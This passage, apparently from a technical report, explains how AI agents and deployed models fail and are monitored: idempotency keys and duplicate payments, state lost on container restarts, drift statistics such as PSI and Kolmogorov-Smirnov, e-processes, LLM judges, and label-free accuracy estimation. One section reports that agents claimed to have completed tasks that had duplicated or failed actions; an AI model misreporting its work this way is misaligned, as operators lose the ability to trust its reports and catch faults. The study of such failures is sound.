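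Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of delayed requests. Until the delayed payment appears, the agent sees exactly what it would see if the first request had been lost. If the request had been lost, the agent would have to pay again to complete the task. Any agent that would pay again after a certain wait will therefore pay twice whenever the delay is longer than that wait.

Waiting works if the longest possible delay is short and known. With delays of exactly 90 seconds, a rule to wait two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of tasks. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, a one-hour wait gave the right result in only 84%.

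A better solution is to make the action idempotent, so that repeating the request has no further effect. Some requests, such as setting a ticket's status to "closed", are already idempotent. A request to pay $400 is not, but a payment service can make it so by accepting an idempotency key, a unique code that the agent sends with the request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the original result instead of paying again.

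When Li let every tool accept such keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% across four models. The models used the keys in 98% of cases without further instruction. Nearly all the remaining duplicates of delayed requests occurred because the agent sent its first request without a key. In two cases, the agent changed the key for the second attempt, for instance by adding "-retry1".

The 0.5% figure depends partly on an instruction that told the agents to do everything exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six models, some of them weaker, their duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could have resolved.

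### Why idempotency does not ensure recovery

An idempotency key prevents a second payment, but the agent still has to find out whether the first went through. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, examined this with a program that carries out an agent's actions. Its full version records each planned action in a ledger, attaches a key, and after a crash checks with the target system whether the action took effect, a step Xu calls reconciliation. The November 2026 experiment ran 7,513 trials on Windows and 7,513 on Linux, replaying the same recorded model responses in every version of the program.

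In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, three simpler versions each produced 117 repeated actions, and the full version produced none. When Xu switched off only reconciliation, there were still no repeated actions. But in all 100 trials in which the program crashed just after an action took effect, it couldn't determine afterwards whether the action had happened. Trials with lost or delayed replies gave the same result.

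In the invoice example, the supplier would have received exactly $400, but the agent's ledger would still list the payment as unfinished. The agent could not safely close the order, and an operator could not tell this payment from one that had failed.

Li, by contrast, proves that idempotency keys are sufficient. The two results are compatible because Li's proof assumes that the agent keeps sending the same request with the same key until it gets an answer, and that the service returns the original outcome. Xu's program does not resend an unfinished action. Idempotency makes resending safe, but the agent must still resend the request, and it must still have the key after a crash. When Xu removed the ledger and related functions, successful recoveries fell from 300 out of 300 to 200.

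With these protections, Xu's full version handled about one seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also did not mark an action as complete without stored evidence, so when Xu caused errors in saving that evidence, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. The trials used only 24 constructed cases and a test system that honoured the keys, so they show how the mechanisms work but can't be used to estimate how often real agents get stuck.

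### Agents that lose their state on restart

Routine maintenance can interrupt an agent, just as a crash can. Companies commonly run agents in containers, which package a program with everything it needs. The platforms that manage containers may stop or replace one at any time, for example to install an update. But software for building agents often relies on conversations and unfinished work still being available later.

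Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026), in *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, examined 433 open-source agent systems built with LangGraph, a popular toolkit. Of the 265 that had to keep information between requests, 99 (37.4%) lost it on a restart and 110 (41.5%) lost it when the platform replaced the container. In 22 of the 99 systems that lost information on a restart, the deployment included permanent storage, but the agent's state never reached it.

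Agents can also lose work that is waiting for a person. Of 56 systems that pause for human input, 23 lost the paused task when they restarted. A payment awaiting a manager's approval could disappear this way before the manager sees it.

Saving information is not enough to restart an agent's work after an interruption. Of 61 systems that ran agents in the background, 54 had no way to resume an interrupted task. Systems that do resume repeat the interrupted step, so if that step had already made a payment, the agent may pay again. In the one system tested for this, resending the request after a crash did repeat the external action.

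Restoring saved state can also bring back the original mistake. Wang and colleagues judged that returning an agent to the moment before its first error would have fixed only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

Mastouri and colleagues based their percentages mainly on reading code, but they also ran 12 of the systems, and 14 of the 16 failures they had predicted occurred. Safeguards in a ready-made component, which were not visible in the public code, prevented the other two. They studied only public projects, and companies that depend on their agents may take more care.

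### When agents repair faults, and when that hides them

Agents get past many errors. In *FrontierChallenge* (2026), which tested agents on scientific work, 94.2% of successful Claude Code runs had at least one tool error, compared with 80.7% of unsuccessful runs. However, agents handle explicit errors better than hidden ones. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found that six older or smaller models treated 91.3% of explicit tool errors as a problem, but only 58.8% of plausible wrong values.

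The strongest models also tend to ask for help when they cannot check past actions. In Li's tests, one tool had no way to look up past actions, and after a fault these models referred the matter to a human operator 87% of the time. They duplicated 13% of these actions, compared with about 30% when they could look up past actions but a delayed request might not appear.

An agent that recovers from a fault can hide it from the operator. Suppose a tool fails on 5% of calls, and the agent tries up to three times. If the failures are independent, 99.99% of tasks still succeed. If the tool's failure rate rises to 20%, 99.2% still succeed, so a chart of completed tasks hardly changes even though the tool fails four times as often. Retries also add load to a tool that may already be overloaded.

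Retries can also hide a fault from the model. In Li's study, when a common kind of client software automatically repeated failed requests before any error reached the model, the share of tasks in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Another safeguard told the model that it would check before any repeat. After a delayed request, GPT-6 Sol then asked the human operator in 3% of cases instead of 12%. Its duplicates rose from 50% to 71% because the safeguard could not detect delayed requests either.

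The agent's own report is not a reliable way to detect such faults. In 90% of the tasks with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the work, and in most of these it listed nothing as uncertain. Checking the final balance can also miss a fault. If an agent notices a double payment and refunds it, the balance is correct even though the company paid twice for a while.

Reports of failure are more reliable than reports of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with records of what they had done. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and in all nine the agent had claimed to have completed the task. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. An operator who reads only the final reports will therefore miss duplicates and failed calls that are easy to find in the bank's list of payments or the tool's error log.

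## Monitoring for change in inputs, outputs and measured quality

A system's own reports can hide its faults, so operators also measure it from outside while it runs. Continuous monitoring means taking these measurements all the time and alerting someone when they change. The bank could monitor five things.

| What to watch | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Service health | Crashes, timeouts, slow answers | Wrong answers that look normal |
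| Input data | Share of payments without a location | A change in which payments are fraudulent |
| Model outputs | Share of payments blocked | Wrong decisions that leave the total unchanged |
| User complaints | Calls about blocked cards | Mistakes that customers don't notice |
| Fixed test questions | Past payments with known outcomes, sent through the live system | Faults that affect other kinds of payment |

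Service health is the easiest to measure because servers already record errors and delays, but averages can hide a problem. OpenAI's status-page notice *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) lists three affected APIs. OpenAI adds that its availability figures combine all customers, models and error types, so an individual customer's experience may differ.

A simple chart of a model's outputs can reveal a large fault. When Cloudflare's older proxy gave all traffic a bot score of zero, a chart of the scores would have shown the change immediately.

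Complaints are informative but sparse. Suppose a service answers a million requests a day, 20% of the answers are bad, and one bad answer in 1,000 leads to a complaint. The service would get about 200 complaints on a normal day, give or take 14. A fault that spoils 4,000 more answers would add only four complaints, too few to notice against the usual variation. The wording of the complaints may still reveal the fault, as when people who wrote in English complain of Thai characters in the answer.

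### Two statistics for comparing data

To monitor inputs, software compares recent data with a reference, usually the training data. Banks have long used the population stability index (PSI) for this. The software sorts the values of one input into groups and calculates each group's share in the reference (*p*) and in the recent data (*q*):

PSI = sum over groups of (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q* / *p*)

Suppose half of the payments in the bank's training data were online, and 60% of its current payments are. Online payments contribute 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.018, and shop payments contribute −0.1 × ln(0.4/0.5), or 0.022. The PSI is about 0.04. No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one group can't cancel a fall in another.

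du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the usual rule of thumb. A PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial one. By this rule the bank's shift is negligible, and the online share would have to reach about 74% to count as substantial. The index also becomes infinite if a group appears in only one of the two data sets.

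The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test suits ordered values, such as distances, and doesn't require sorting them into groups. For each distance, the software calculates the share of payments at or below it in the reference data and in the recent data. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 70% of the reference payments but only 62% of the recent ones were within 10 kilometres of home, and the gap is no larger at any other distance, the statistic is 0.08. The test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. If that probability is below 5%, engineers usually call the difference statistically significant, and the monitor raises an alarm.

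### Why significant changes can be trivial

With *n* cases on each side, the smallest gap that triggers an alarm at the 5% level is about 1.36 × √(2/*n*).

| Cases on each side | Smallest gap that triggers an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.061 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 |

With a million payments in each sample, the alarm would go off if the share within 10 kilometres of home moved from 70.0% to 70.2%. A statistically significant change is probably real, but it can still be too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large only 0.15% of the time. The test therefore rejects the hypothesis of no change, although few bankers would worry about a difference of half a percentage point.

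Real data show the same effect. *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared US cancer patients from different years by age, sex and cancer type. Most of the differences were significant on the chi-square test, another common significance test, even after a strict correction, but a measure of their size never exceeded 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

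One remedy is to base the alarm on the size of the change. To measure it, du Pisanie and colleagues suggest the overlap between the two distributions, calculated by taking the smaller of the two shares in each group and adding them up. The overlap is 99.5% for the half-point rise in male customers and 90% for the bank's shift to online payments. A manager can understand this number without statistical training, but someone still has to decide how much overlap is enough.

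The PSI has the opposite weakness and raises false alarms when there are few cases. If the reference is large, chance alone produces an average PSI of about (number of groups − 1) / (number of recent cases), which is 0.18 with ten groups and 50 cases. Singh (*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on a data set with 14 inputs and no drift. At an alarm threshold of 0.2, the PSI gave false alarms on all 30 days when there were 50 cases a day, on 29 days when there were 100, and on an average of 1.6 days when there were 200.

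### Two hundred inputs, tested every day

At the 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the bank's model has 200 inputs and the bank tests each one daily, it gets about ten false alarms a day (200 × 0.05), and the engineers will soon stop reading the alarms.

A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This lowers the threshold for each input to 0.025% and limits the chance of any false alarm on a given day to at most 5%. It also makes the tests less sensitive. With 1,000 payments on each side, the gap needed for an alarm rises from 0.061 to 0.095. Because the bank repeats the tests every day, it can still expect a false alarm roughly every three weeks. Singh concludes that the correction reduces both false alarms and sensitivity, although the paper's detailed counts of false alarms are the same with and without it.

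Sequential tests account for the repetition. One kind, the e-process, works like a series of fair bets. Suppose 20% of payments are normally online. The bank starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.4 after each online payment and by 0.9 after each payment made any other way. As long as the online share stays at 20%, the average multiplier is exactly 1 (0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9), so the score does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the bank continues and however often it checks.

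If the online share rises to 40%, a score near 1 typically reaches 20 after about 40 payments. To monitor all 200 inputs, the bank can raise the threshold to 4,000 (200 × 20). The alarm then comes after about 120 payments, and the chance that any input ever causes a false alarm is still at most 5%.

The score tends to shrink while the data don't change, which delays a later alarm, so better versions use earlier data to set the size of each bet. The guarantee also covers only false alarms that arise by chance. The test will still detect real changes that need no response, such as customers shopping online more at weekends.

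*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared the two approaches on simulated streams of quality scores with no drift. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every new score, gave a false alarm on 75% of the streams, compared with 3% for an e-process.

### When drift and accuracy part ways

Even a correct drift alarm doesn't show that the model has become less accurate. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a simple example, an input that is pure noise. If the distribution of that input shifts, the data has changed, but there is no reason to expect worse predictions.

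Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, found real drift in a set of 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. Their detector, which used both the images and the model's outputs, picked up the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, although the model's average ROC-AUC for 14 findings barely changed. Detection depended heavily on the number of images. With 4,000, the detector picked up a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it missed even the largest increase tested. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

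The reverse is more dangerous. In *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention*, Mismar, Saleh and colleagues (2026) built a model that used about 800 inputs to predict which customers would leave a mobile operator with tens of millions of prepaid customers. They monitored each input's population stability index (PSI) and share of missing values, and later compared the predictions with what customers had done.

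| | First period | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of leavers the model caught (recall) | 76% | 75% |
| Share of flagged customers who left (precision) | about 74% | about 46% |
| Inputs with a PSI above the limit | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Inputs with too many missing values | 0% | 0% |

(The precision figures are calculated from the paper's recall and F1, a score that combines precision and recall.) For every 1,000 customers who left, the number of loyal customers wrongly flagged rose from about 270 to about 900. Mismar and colleagues write that the drift indicators "do not explain this drop". Their PSI limit of 0.45 was unusually high, so it could have missed many moderate shifts. It is also possible that the inputs stayed much the same while customers' reasons for leaving changed, a concept shift that would not show in the inputs.

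Some indicators may be more useful than others. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four unchanged hospital models for 18 to 24 months. Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual frequencies, declined first. The calibration slope, one measure of this agreement, is ideally 1, and a lower value means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low. A sepsis model's slope fell from 0.99 to 0.86 in the first six months and later to 0.69, while its ROC-AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.79 and then to 0.75.

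Missing inputs were associated with the loss of calibration in all four models, and late data in three, while changes in the patients' demographics had almost no association with it in any. Both missing and late data can be detected at prediction time, whereas one model's diagnoses took up to eight weeks to confirm. The study covers a single healthcare organisation and shows associations, not causes, and at the mobile operator missing values gave no warning. Still, counting missing and late inputs takes little effort and seems worth doing before anything more elaborate.

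An alarm about an input doesn't show why the input changed, either. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service whose records show falling activity. People may be listening less and about to cancel, or the software may have failed to match some users to their activity and filled in zeros, in which case those users are as loyal as before. Recorded activity can fall by the same amount in both cases, but the remedies differ.

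Tests that check one input at a time also miss changes in how inputs relate to each other. Suppose customers used to make large payments near home and small ones far away, and the pattern has now reversed. The distributions of amounts and distances are unchanged, but the combination is new and may well indicate fraud.

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, added artificial drift to a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, and tried to detect it with tests that examine several columns together. The best test, maximum mean discrepancy, detected 80.4% of the strong drift with 3.2% false alarms. Column-by-column Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests flagged everything, because the table contained ID numbers that differed between samples even without drift. When the drift altered fewer than 0.6% of the outcomes, even the best test was unreliable.

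Singh's results were nearly the opposite. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected the largest shift on up to 90% of days, and maximum mean discrepancy detected almost nothing. But Singh had shifted only one column, people's ages, which favours a test that checks each column separately. An operator who doesn't know what kind of drift to expect has a reason to run both tests.

### How many graded answers it takes to see a small loss

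The alternative is to measure quality directly by grading a sample of the system's answers. For small losses the sample has to be large. To compare an old version with success rate *p*₁ and a new one with success rate *p*₂, the number of graded answers needed from each is about:

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the loss if it is real (80% power). For a fall from 80% to 77%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.0009, or about 2,900 answers per version. Someone who grades 100 answers a day would need about two months to grade both versions.

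Losses that affect few requests are much harder to detect. Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing bug did at first, and cuts their success rate from 80% to 30%. The overall rate falls by 0.4 percentage points (0.008 × 50), from 80% to 79.6%. Detecting this takes about 158,000 graded answers per version, because halving the size of a loss roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it.

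Splitting the results makes such a fault far easier to find. If all the affected requests go to one server, a comparison of that server with a healthy one concerns a fall from 80% to 30%, and about a dozen answers from each are enough. The operator doesn't know beforehand which server is faulty, so it has to test them all and correct for the number of tests. With 125 servers that each handle 0.8% of the traffic, the formula gives about 29 answers per server, or 3,600 in total. (It is only approximate for samples this small.)

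In Li's simulations, when quality fell on only one topic and one grading criterion, a test on the pooled scores never detected the drop, even with a strong judge grading 30% of the answers. Separate tests for each topic detected it with the same amount of grading. In the X-ray study, scores for individual diseases were also more sensitive to changes in the patients than averages over all diseases.

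A split can also show that only the mix of requests has changed. For example, the bank's overall error rate rose because more customers paid online, but the rate for each kind of payment stayed the same.

All this works only if the logs record the variable that the fault depends on. An operator can split the data by server, chip type, model version, app version, language or user group, but a fault that depends on an unrecorded variable stays hidden in the average. The Claude Code bug that appeared after an hour's inactivity would have stood out in a comparison by idle time, but few people would think to make that comparison.

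### Fixed test questions on the live system

An operator can send a fixed set of test questions through the live system every day or every hour and compare the scores. The mix of easy and hard questions can't change, and the operator knows the correct answers from the start.

Repeating the same questions also reduces the number needed, because the two versions can be compared on each question. Suppose that, of all the questions, 5% are answered correctly only by the old version and 2% only by the new one. The net loss is again 3 points, but the other 93% of the questions no longer add noise to the comparison. About 600 questions are then enough, instead of 2,900 separate answers per version. The reduction is smaller if the model answers the same question differently from one day to the next, as language models often do.

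The test questions have to take the same route as users' requests, or they will miss faults such as Anthropic's routing bug. Even then, a test of 1,000 questions would hit the fault in the 0.8% example only about eight times. Repeating the test helps because the results accumulate, and the operator can also split them by server.

A fixed set of test questions also becomes outdated as users make new kinds of request and some correct answers change. A stable score therefore shows that the system still performs as it used to on these questions, which is useful for detecting a faulty update but provides little evidence about distribution shift.

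### Language models as judges

Grading thousands of live answers by hand is expensive, so many companies have another language model, called a judge, score them against written criteria. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that judges pass some bad answers and fail some good ones, yet most evaluation software treats their verdicts as correct or applies only rough corrections.

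Errors of this kind make real drops in quality look smaller. Suppose a judge passes 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. If true success falls 3 points, from 80% to 77%, the share of answers that pass falls only 2.55 points, from 78% to 75.45%. Detecting this smaller drop takes about 4,300 graded answers per version, compared with about 2,900 if the judge made no errors.

Unequal errors are worse, because they can reverse the result. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a new version raises true success from 63% to 65%, but the judge recognises good answers from it 3 percentage points less often, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. The judge's scores then show a loss of 0.25 points. The judge described above reproduces this result:

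- Old version: 0.95 × 63% + 0.10 × 37% = 63.55%
- New version: 0.92 × 65% + 0.10 × 35% = 63.30%

Grading more answers only measures the wrong number more precisely, so the operator has to check the judge against human grades for both versions.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) lists other properties worth testing, including whether the verdict flips when two answers swap places, whether the judge prefers longer answers, and whether several judges make the same mistakes, which would make a panel hardly better than a single judge.

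The judge can also change over time, since it is often a hosted model that its provider may update. A falling score could then mean a worse product or a stricter judge. To distinguish the two, Li uses a fixed set of 200 old answers with human grades. After every five live answers, the current judge regrades one of the 200. The answers and their human grades never change, so if the gap between the human and judge grades grows or shrinks, the judge must have changed. Li monitors this gap with one e-process and the live scores with another.

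Li tested this by replaying two public collections of human-rated answers. When a newer, more lenient model replaced the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on the first collection and in 50 of 60 on the second. It never attributed the change to the product, partly because a lenient judge raises scores and the monitor was set to detect only falls. Instructing the judge to grade more strictly was a harder test because it made the product look worse. With enough time for the comparison, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first collection and in all runs on the second.

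The method must detect a change in the judge from the human-graded answers before the live scores raise a false alarm about the product. When Li used only 50 human-graded answers and had the judge regrade one after every 20 live answers, the method wrongly attributed a change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs. The better-equipped version cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge grade every live answer, and it missed about a third of the real declines in one topic of the first collection. If the judge and the product change at about the same time, the method reports only the change in the judge, so the operator has to repair the judge and regrade the live answers to find out whether the product has also become worse.

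## Estimating accuracy without correct answers

Operators can grade a system's answers only if they have labels, and labels often arrive late or never. A bank learns that a payment was fraudulent when a customer disputes it or an investigator closes the case. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts this delay at 30 to 180 days. For consumer loans the wait is 12 to 36 months, because nobody knows earlier whether the borrower will repay. Other labels are expensive because an expert has to produce each one. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate accuracy from a model's inputs and outputs alone.

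### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Some labels never appear because someone acts on the prediction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a high predicted risk with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, blood pressure never falls, and the record looks the same as a false alarm.

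Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop low blood pressure without treatment. If treatment prevents 40 of those cases, only 20 of the 100 alarms appear correct, and measured precision drops from 60% to 20%. A more effective treatment would lower measured precision further.

The opposite can also happen, as in another example from Balcarcel and colleagues. A hospital offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model puts a transplant patient's chance at 9%, so the patient doesn't get the machine and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts 0% for similar patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients this way and still rank them well after deployment, and that less accurate ranking can be a sign that the model is helping.

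One remedy is a hold-out group, whose members receive standard care whatever the model predicts. Their outcomes can still be used as labels, but *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that such groups are hard to set up.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a way to find out beforehand whether predictions change outcomes. While collecting the training data, researchers assign predictions at random and compare the outcomes of the two groups. If the outcome occurs at rates *p*₀ and *p*₁, and *s* is their sum, the number of cases needed in each group is about:

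3.84 × *s*(2 − *s*) / [2(*p*₀ − *p*₁)²]

For rates of 30% and 20%, this gives 144 cases per group, and for 20% and 19%, about 12,000. With groups of these sizes, the test has only about an even chance of detecting the effect, and an 80% chance requires roughly twice as many cases. Random predictions also mean that some high-risk patients are treated as low-risk, so a hospital may not be able to run the test.

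### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

Even when predictions don't affect outcomes, a monitor without labels has a basic limit. Suppose the bank's model approves 900 shop payments and blocks 100 online payments in one day. Here are two worlds in which this could happen.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900 in shops, 100 online | 900 in shops, 100 online |
| Model's decisions | 900 approved, 100 blocked | 900 approved, 100 blocked |
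| Fraudulent payments | All 100 online payments | 10 of the online payments |
| Accuracy | 100% | 91% |

Suppose every recorded detail of the payments and every model score are also the same in both worlds. A label-free monitor calculates its alarm from these data and possibly some random numbers, so the alarm has the same probability in both worlds. If the bank limits false alarms in world A to 5%, the monitor will detect the problem in world B at most 5% of the time.

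The argument holds for any number of payments. With a million, the bank would know very precisely what share were made online but still wouldn't know how many were fraudulent. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about methods that output a set of plausible answers.

A bank that moves from world A to world B has experienced a pure concept shift. Solozobov simulated one on 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club by changing the repayment labels and leaving the inputs alone. Four label-free signals, including the distributions of scores and of the model's confidence, did not change at all in any period. This result follows from the test's design, but it shows that combining several such signals still doesn't detect this kind of shift.

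Estimating accuracy therefore requires an assumption about how the new labels relate to the old ones. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, for an arbitrary classifier, this assumption must allow only one possible relationship between inputs and correct answers. They also show that two common assumptions, covariate shift and label shift, can give different error rates for the same data.

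The clinic's test is right for 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people, so when 10% of people are sick, it gives 180 alarms per 1,000 people. Suppose the number of alarms falls to 116 per 1,000, and the clinic knows nothing else.

- Under label shift, the test works as before but the disease has become rarer. Then 2% of people are sick, and the test is wrong for 100 people in 1,000.
- Under covariate shift, an alarm still means an even chance of disease, and a negative result means the same as before too. The test is then wrong for only about 69 people in 1,000.

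The clinic could choose between these estimates by checking whether some of the people with alarms are sick, but not by counting more alarms. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) describes a formal version of this check, which uses labels as they arrive to test a correction estimated without them.

### The model's own confidence

Many classifiers give a confidence with each answer. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old labelled cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. The share of new cases above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy. For example, if the model was right on 920 of 1,000 old payments and 920 of the 1,000 had a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 850 of 1,000 new payments are above it, the estimated accuracy is 85%.

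The estimates assume that the link between confidence and correctness stays the same. For newly collected versions of the ImageNet photographs, they were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 points for averaging the model's confidence. When the new pictures showed unfamiliar subtypes of the same categories, the average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points across data sets.

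A model can also give a wrong answer with high confidence. In the bank's formula, an outdated home address 1,200 kilometres from the shop gives a fraud probability of 0.98, so the method would count this decision as almost certainly correct.

### Disagreement between models

Another approach compares the model with alternatives that fit the training data about equally well. Suppose nearly all distant payments in the training data also took place at night. A model that relies on distance and one that relies on the time of day make the same decisions. If customers start making distant payments during the day, the two models disagree, which suggests that the training data no longer determine the answer.

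Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turned this idea into a monitor called D3M. It has three stages:

1. Train the model with a final layer that produces a range of plausible scores for each case instead of a single score.
2. Take a batch of familiar cases that the model did not train on, and draw 5,000 alternative sets of predictions from these ranges. Record the largest share of cases on which any set disagrees with the model's usual predictions. Repeat this for 1,000 batches.
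3. Do the same calculation for a batch of live cases. Raise an alarm if the largest disagreement is higher than in 90% of the recorded batches.

For instance, in 90% of 50-case batches of familiar data, the largest disagreement might be 13 cases or fewer. A live batch whose largest disagreement was 19 cases would then raise an alarm. The live monitor needs neither labels nor the original training data, which helps hospitals that can't keep patients' records on the machine that runs the model.

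The guarantee applies to an idealised version that searches all models that fit the training data well enough. If the new data do not increase disagreement, the false-alarm rate is at most slightly above the chosen 10%, and the excess shrinks quickly as the training set grows. If the new data increase the largest possible disagreement, the monitor will very probably detect the shift, given enough cases.

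Both results assume that the correct answer for each input has not changed, so D3M can't be relied on to detect a concept shift. It can also miss other harmful shifts if the alternatives already disagreed strongly on familiar data, because the largest disagreement may not rise when the model becomes less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues prove that when it doesn't rise, the detection rate is about as low as the false-alarm rate, however many cases the monitor uses. Such misses are less likely with a more accurate model because fewer alternatives fit as well as it does.

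D3M was tested on three public datasets in which the model was known to do worse on the new data. The table gives the share of batches for which D3M raised an alarm.

| New data | 10 cases | 50 cases | 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 38% | 69% | 99% |
| Newly collected small photographs | 40% | 74% | 99% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 89% | 99% | 100% |

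These averages include only training runs in which D3M's false-alarm rate on familiar data was below 10%. The researchers repeated the training until they had ten such runs, so the table doesn't show how often calibration fails. Results also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for heart patients and batches of 50.

A larger test used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on earlier patients lost little accuracy after 2017, and D3M raised few alarms. When the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the test data, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change. All the rival methods detected it too, so D3M's advantage in this test was raising fewer alarms about harmless changes.

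### Correcting many predictions with a few labels

If an operator can obtain even a few labels, it no longer has to trust the estimate blindly. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to guess the labels of many live cases, then use a few true labels to measure how wrong the guesses make the estimate:

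corrected loss = average estimated loss on unlabelled cases + average of (true loss − estimated loss) on labelled cases

Suppose a bank's model classifies 10,000 payments as fraudulent or legitimate, and a second model's guesses disagree with it on 5% of them. An investigator checks 200 randomly chosen payments. The bank's model disagrees with the guesses on 8 of these (4%) but with the true labels on 14 (7%). The guesses therefore understate the error rate by 3 percentage points, and adding these to the original 5% gives a corrected estimate of 8%.

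The investigator's sample alone would have given 7%. The corrected figure is higher because the 200 checked payments happened to have a lower rate of apparent mistakes than the other 10,000. It is also more precise. If the guesses missed seven real mistakes among the 200 payments and flagged one that wasn't real, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the sample alone. The bank would have to check about 60% more payments to get the same precision without the second model.

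Poor guesses can make the estimate noisier, but they do not bias it, because the correction removes their average error. To limit this noise, Zhang and colleagues multiply both terms that use guesses by a weight calculated from earlier data. If the guesses are useless, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the true labels.

The monitor tracks the average loss since deployment. It calculates a lower bound on this average and an upper bound on the average loss before deployment, and raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set limit, however bad the guesses are and however the data change. The method does assume that the labelled cases are a random sample of the same stream as the unlabelled ones. Customer complaints are not a random sample, because customers complain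 about some mistakes much more often than others.

In the experiments, each time step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones, and the limit on false alarms was a generous 25%. The researchers first added gradually more noise to the pictures given to an image classifier. The true average loss passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the labelled cases raised one at about step 800. A label-free monitor raised no alarm during the test.

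They also monitored a small language model that received harder questions from step 200 onwards. Its true loss passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with the combined method and 530 with labels alone. The alarm came earlier when the second model made better guesses, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with 509 with a much smaller model.

Using unlabelled cases shortened the delay by roughly an eighth to a fifth in the main comparisons. The delays were long partly because the monitor averages over the whole time since deployment, so good early performance masks a later decline for a while. The monitor suits an operator who wants to detect lasting deterioration, but not one who has to catch a bad update within an hour.

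### Separating damaged data from a changed population

None of these methods identifies what the operator needs to repair. Counterfactual model testing, which Leest and colleagues propose, can help by recreating current conditions on older cases whose labels are known. It treats damage to the data and changes in the population separately, because either can cause the same change in the inputs.

Suppose the bank's logs show that 30% of payments now arrive without a location, and that customers have started to shop later in the day. The bank takes last year's labelled payments and replaces the location with zeros in a random 30% of them, as the live software does when the location is missing. It then gives evening payments more weight so that the old data match the current mix of payments, using only inputs that the fault has not affected to set the weights. Finally, it runs the model on the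 altered payments and compares the results with the known labels.

If the model catches 70% of the fraud in this test, the bank uses that figure as its estimate of the model's current performance. The bank then restores the locations, keeps the new weights and runs the model again. If the model now catches 82%, repairing the terminals should raise the share of fraud caught by about 12 percentage points.

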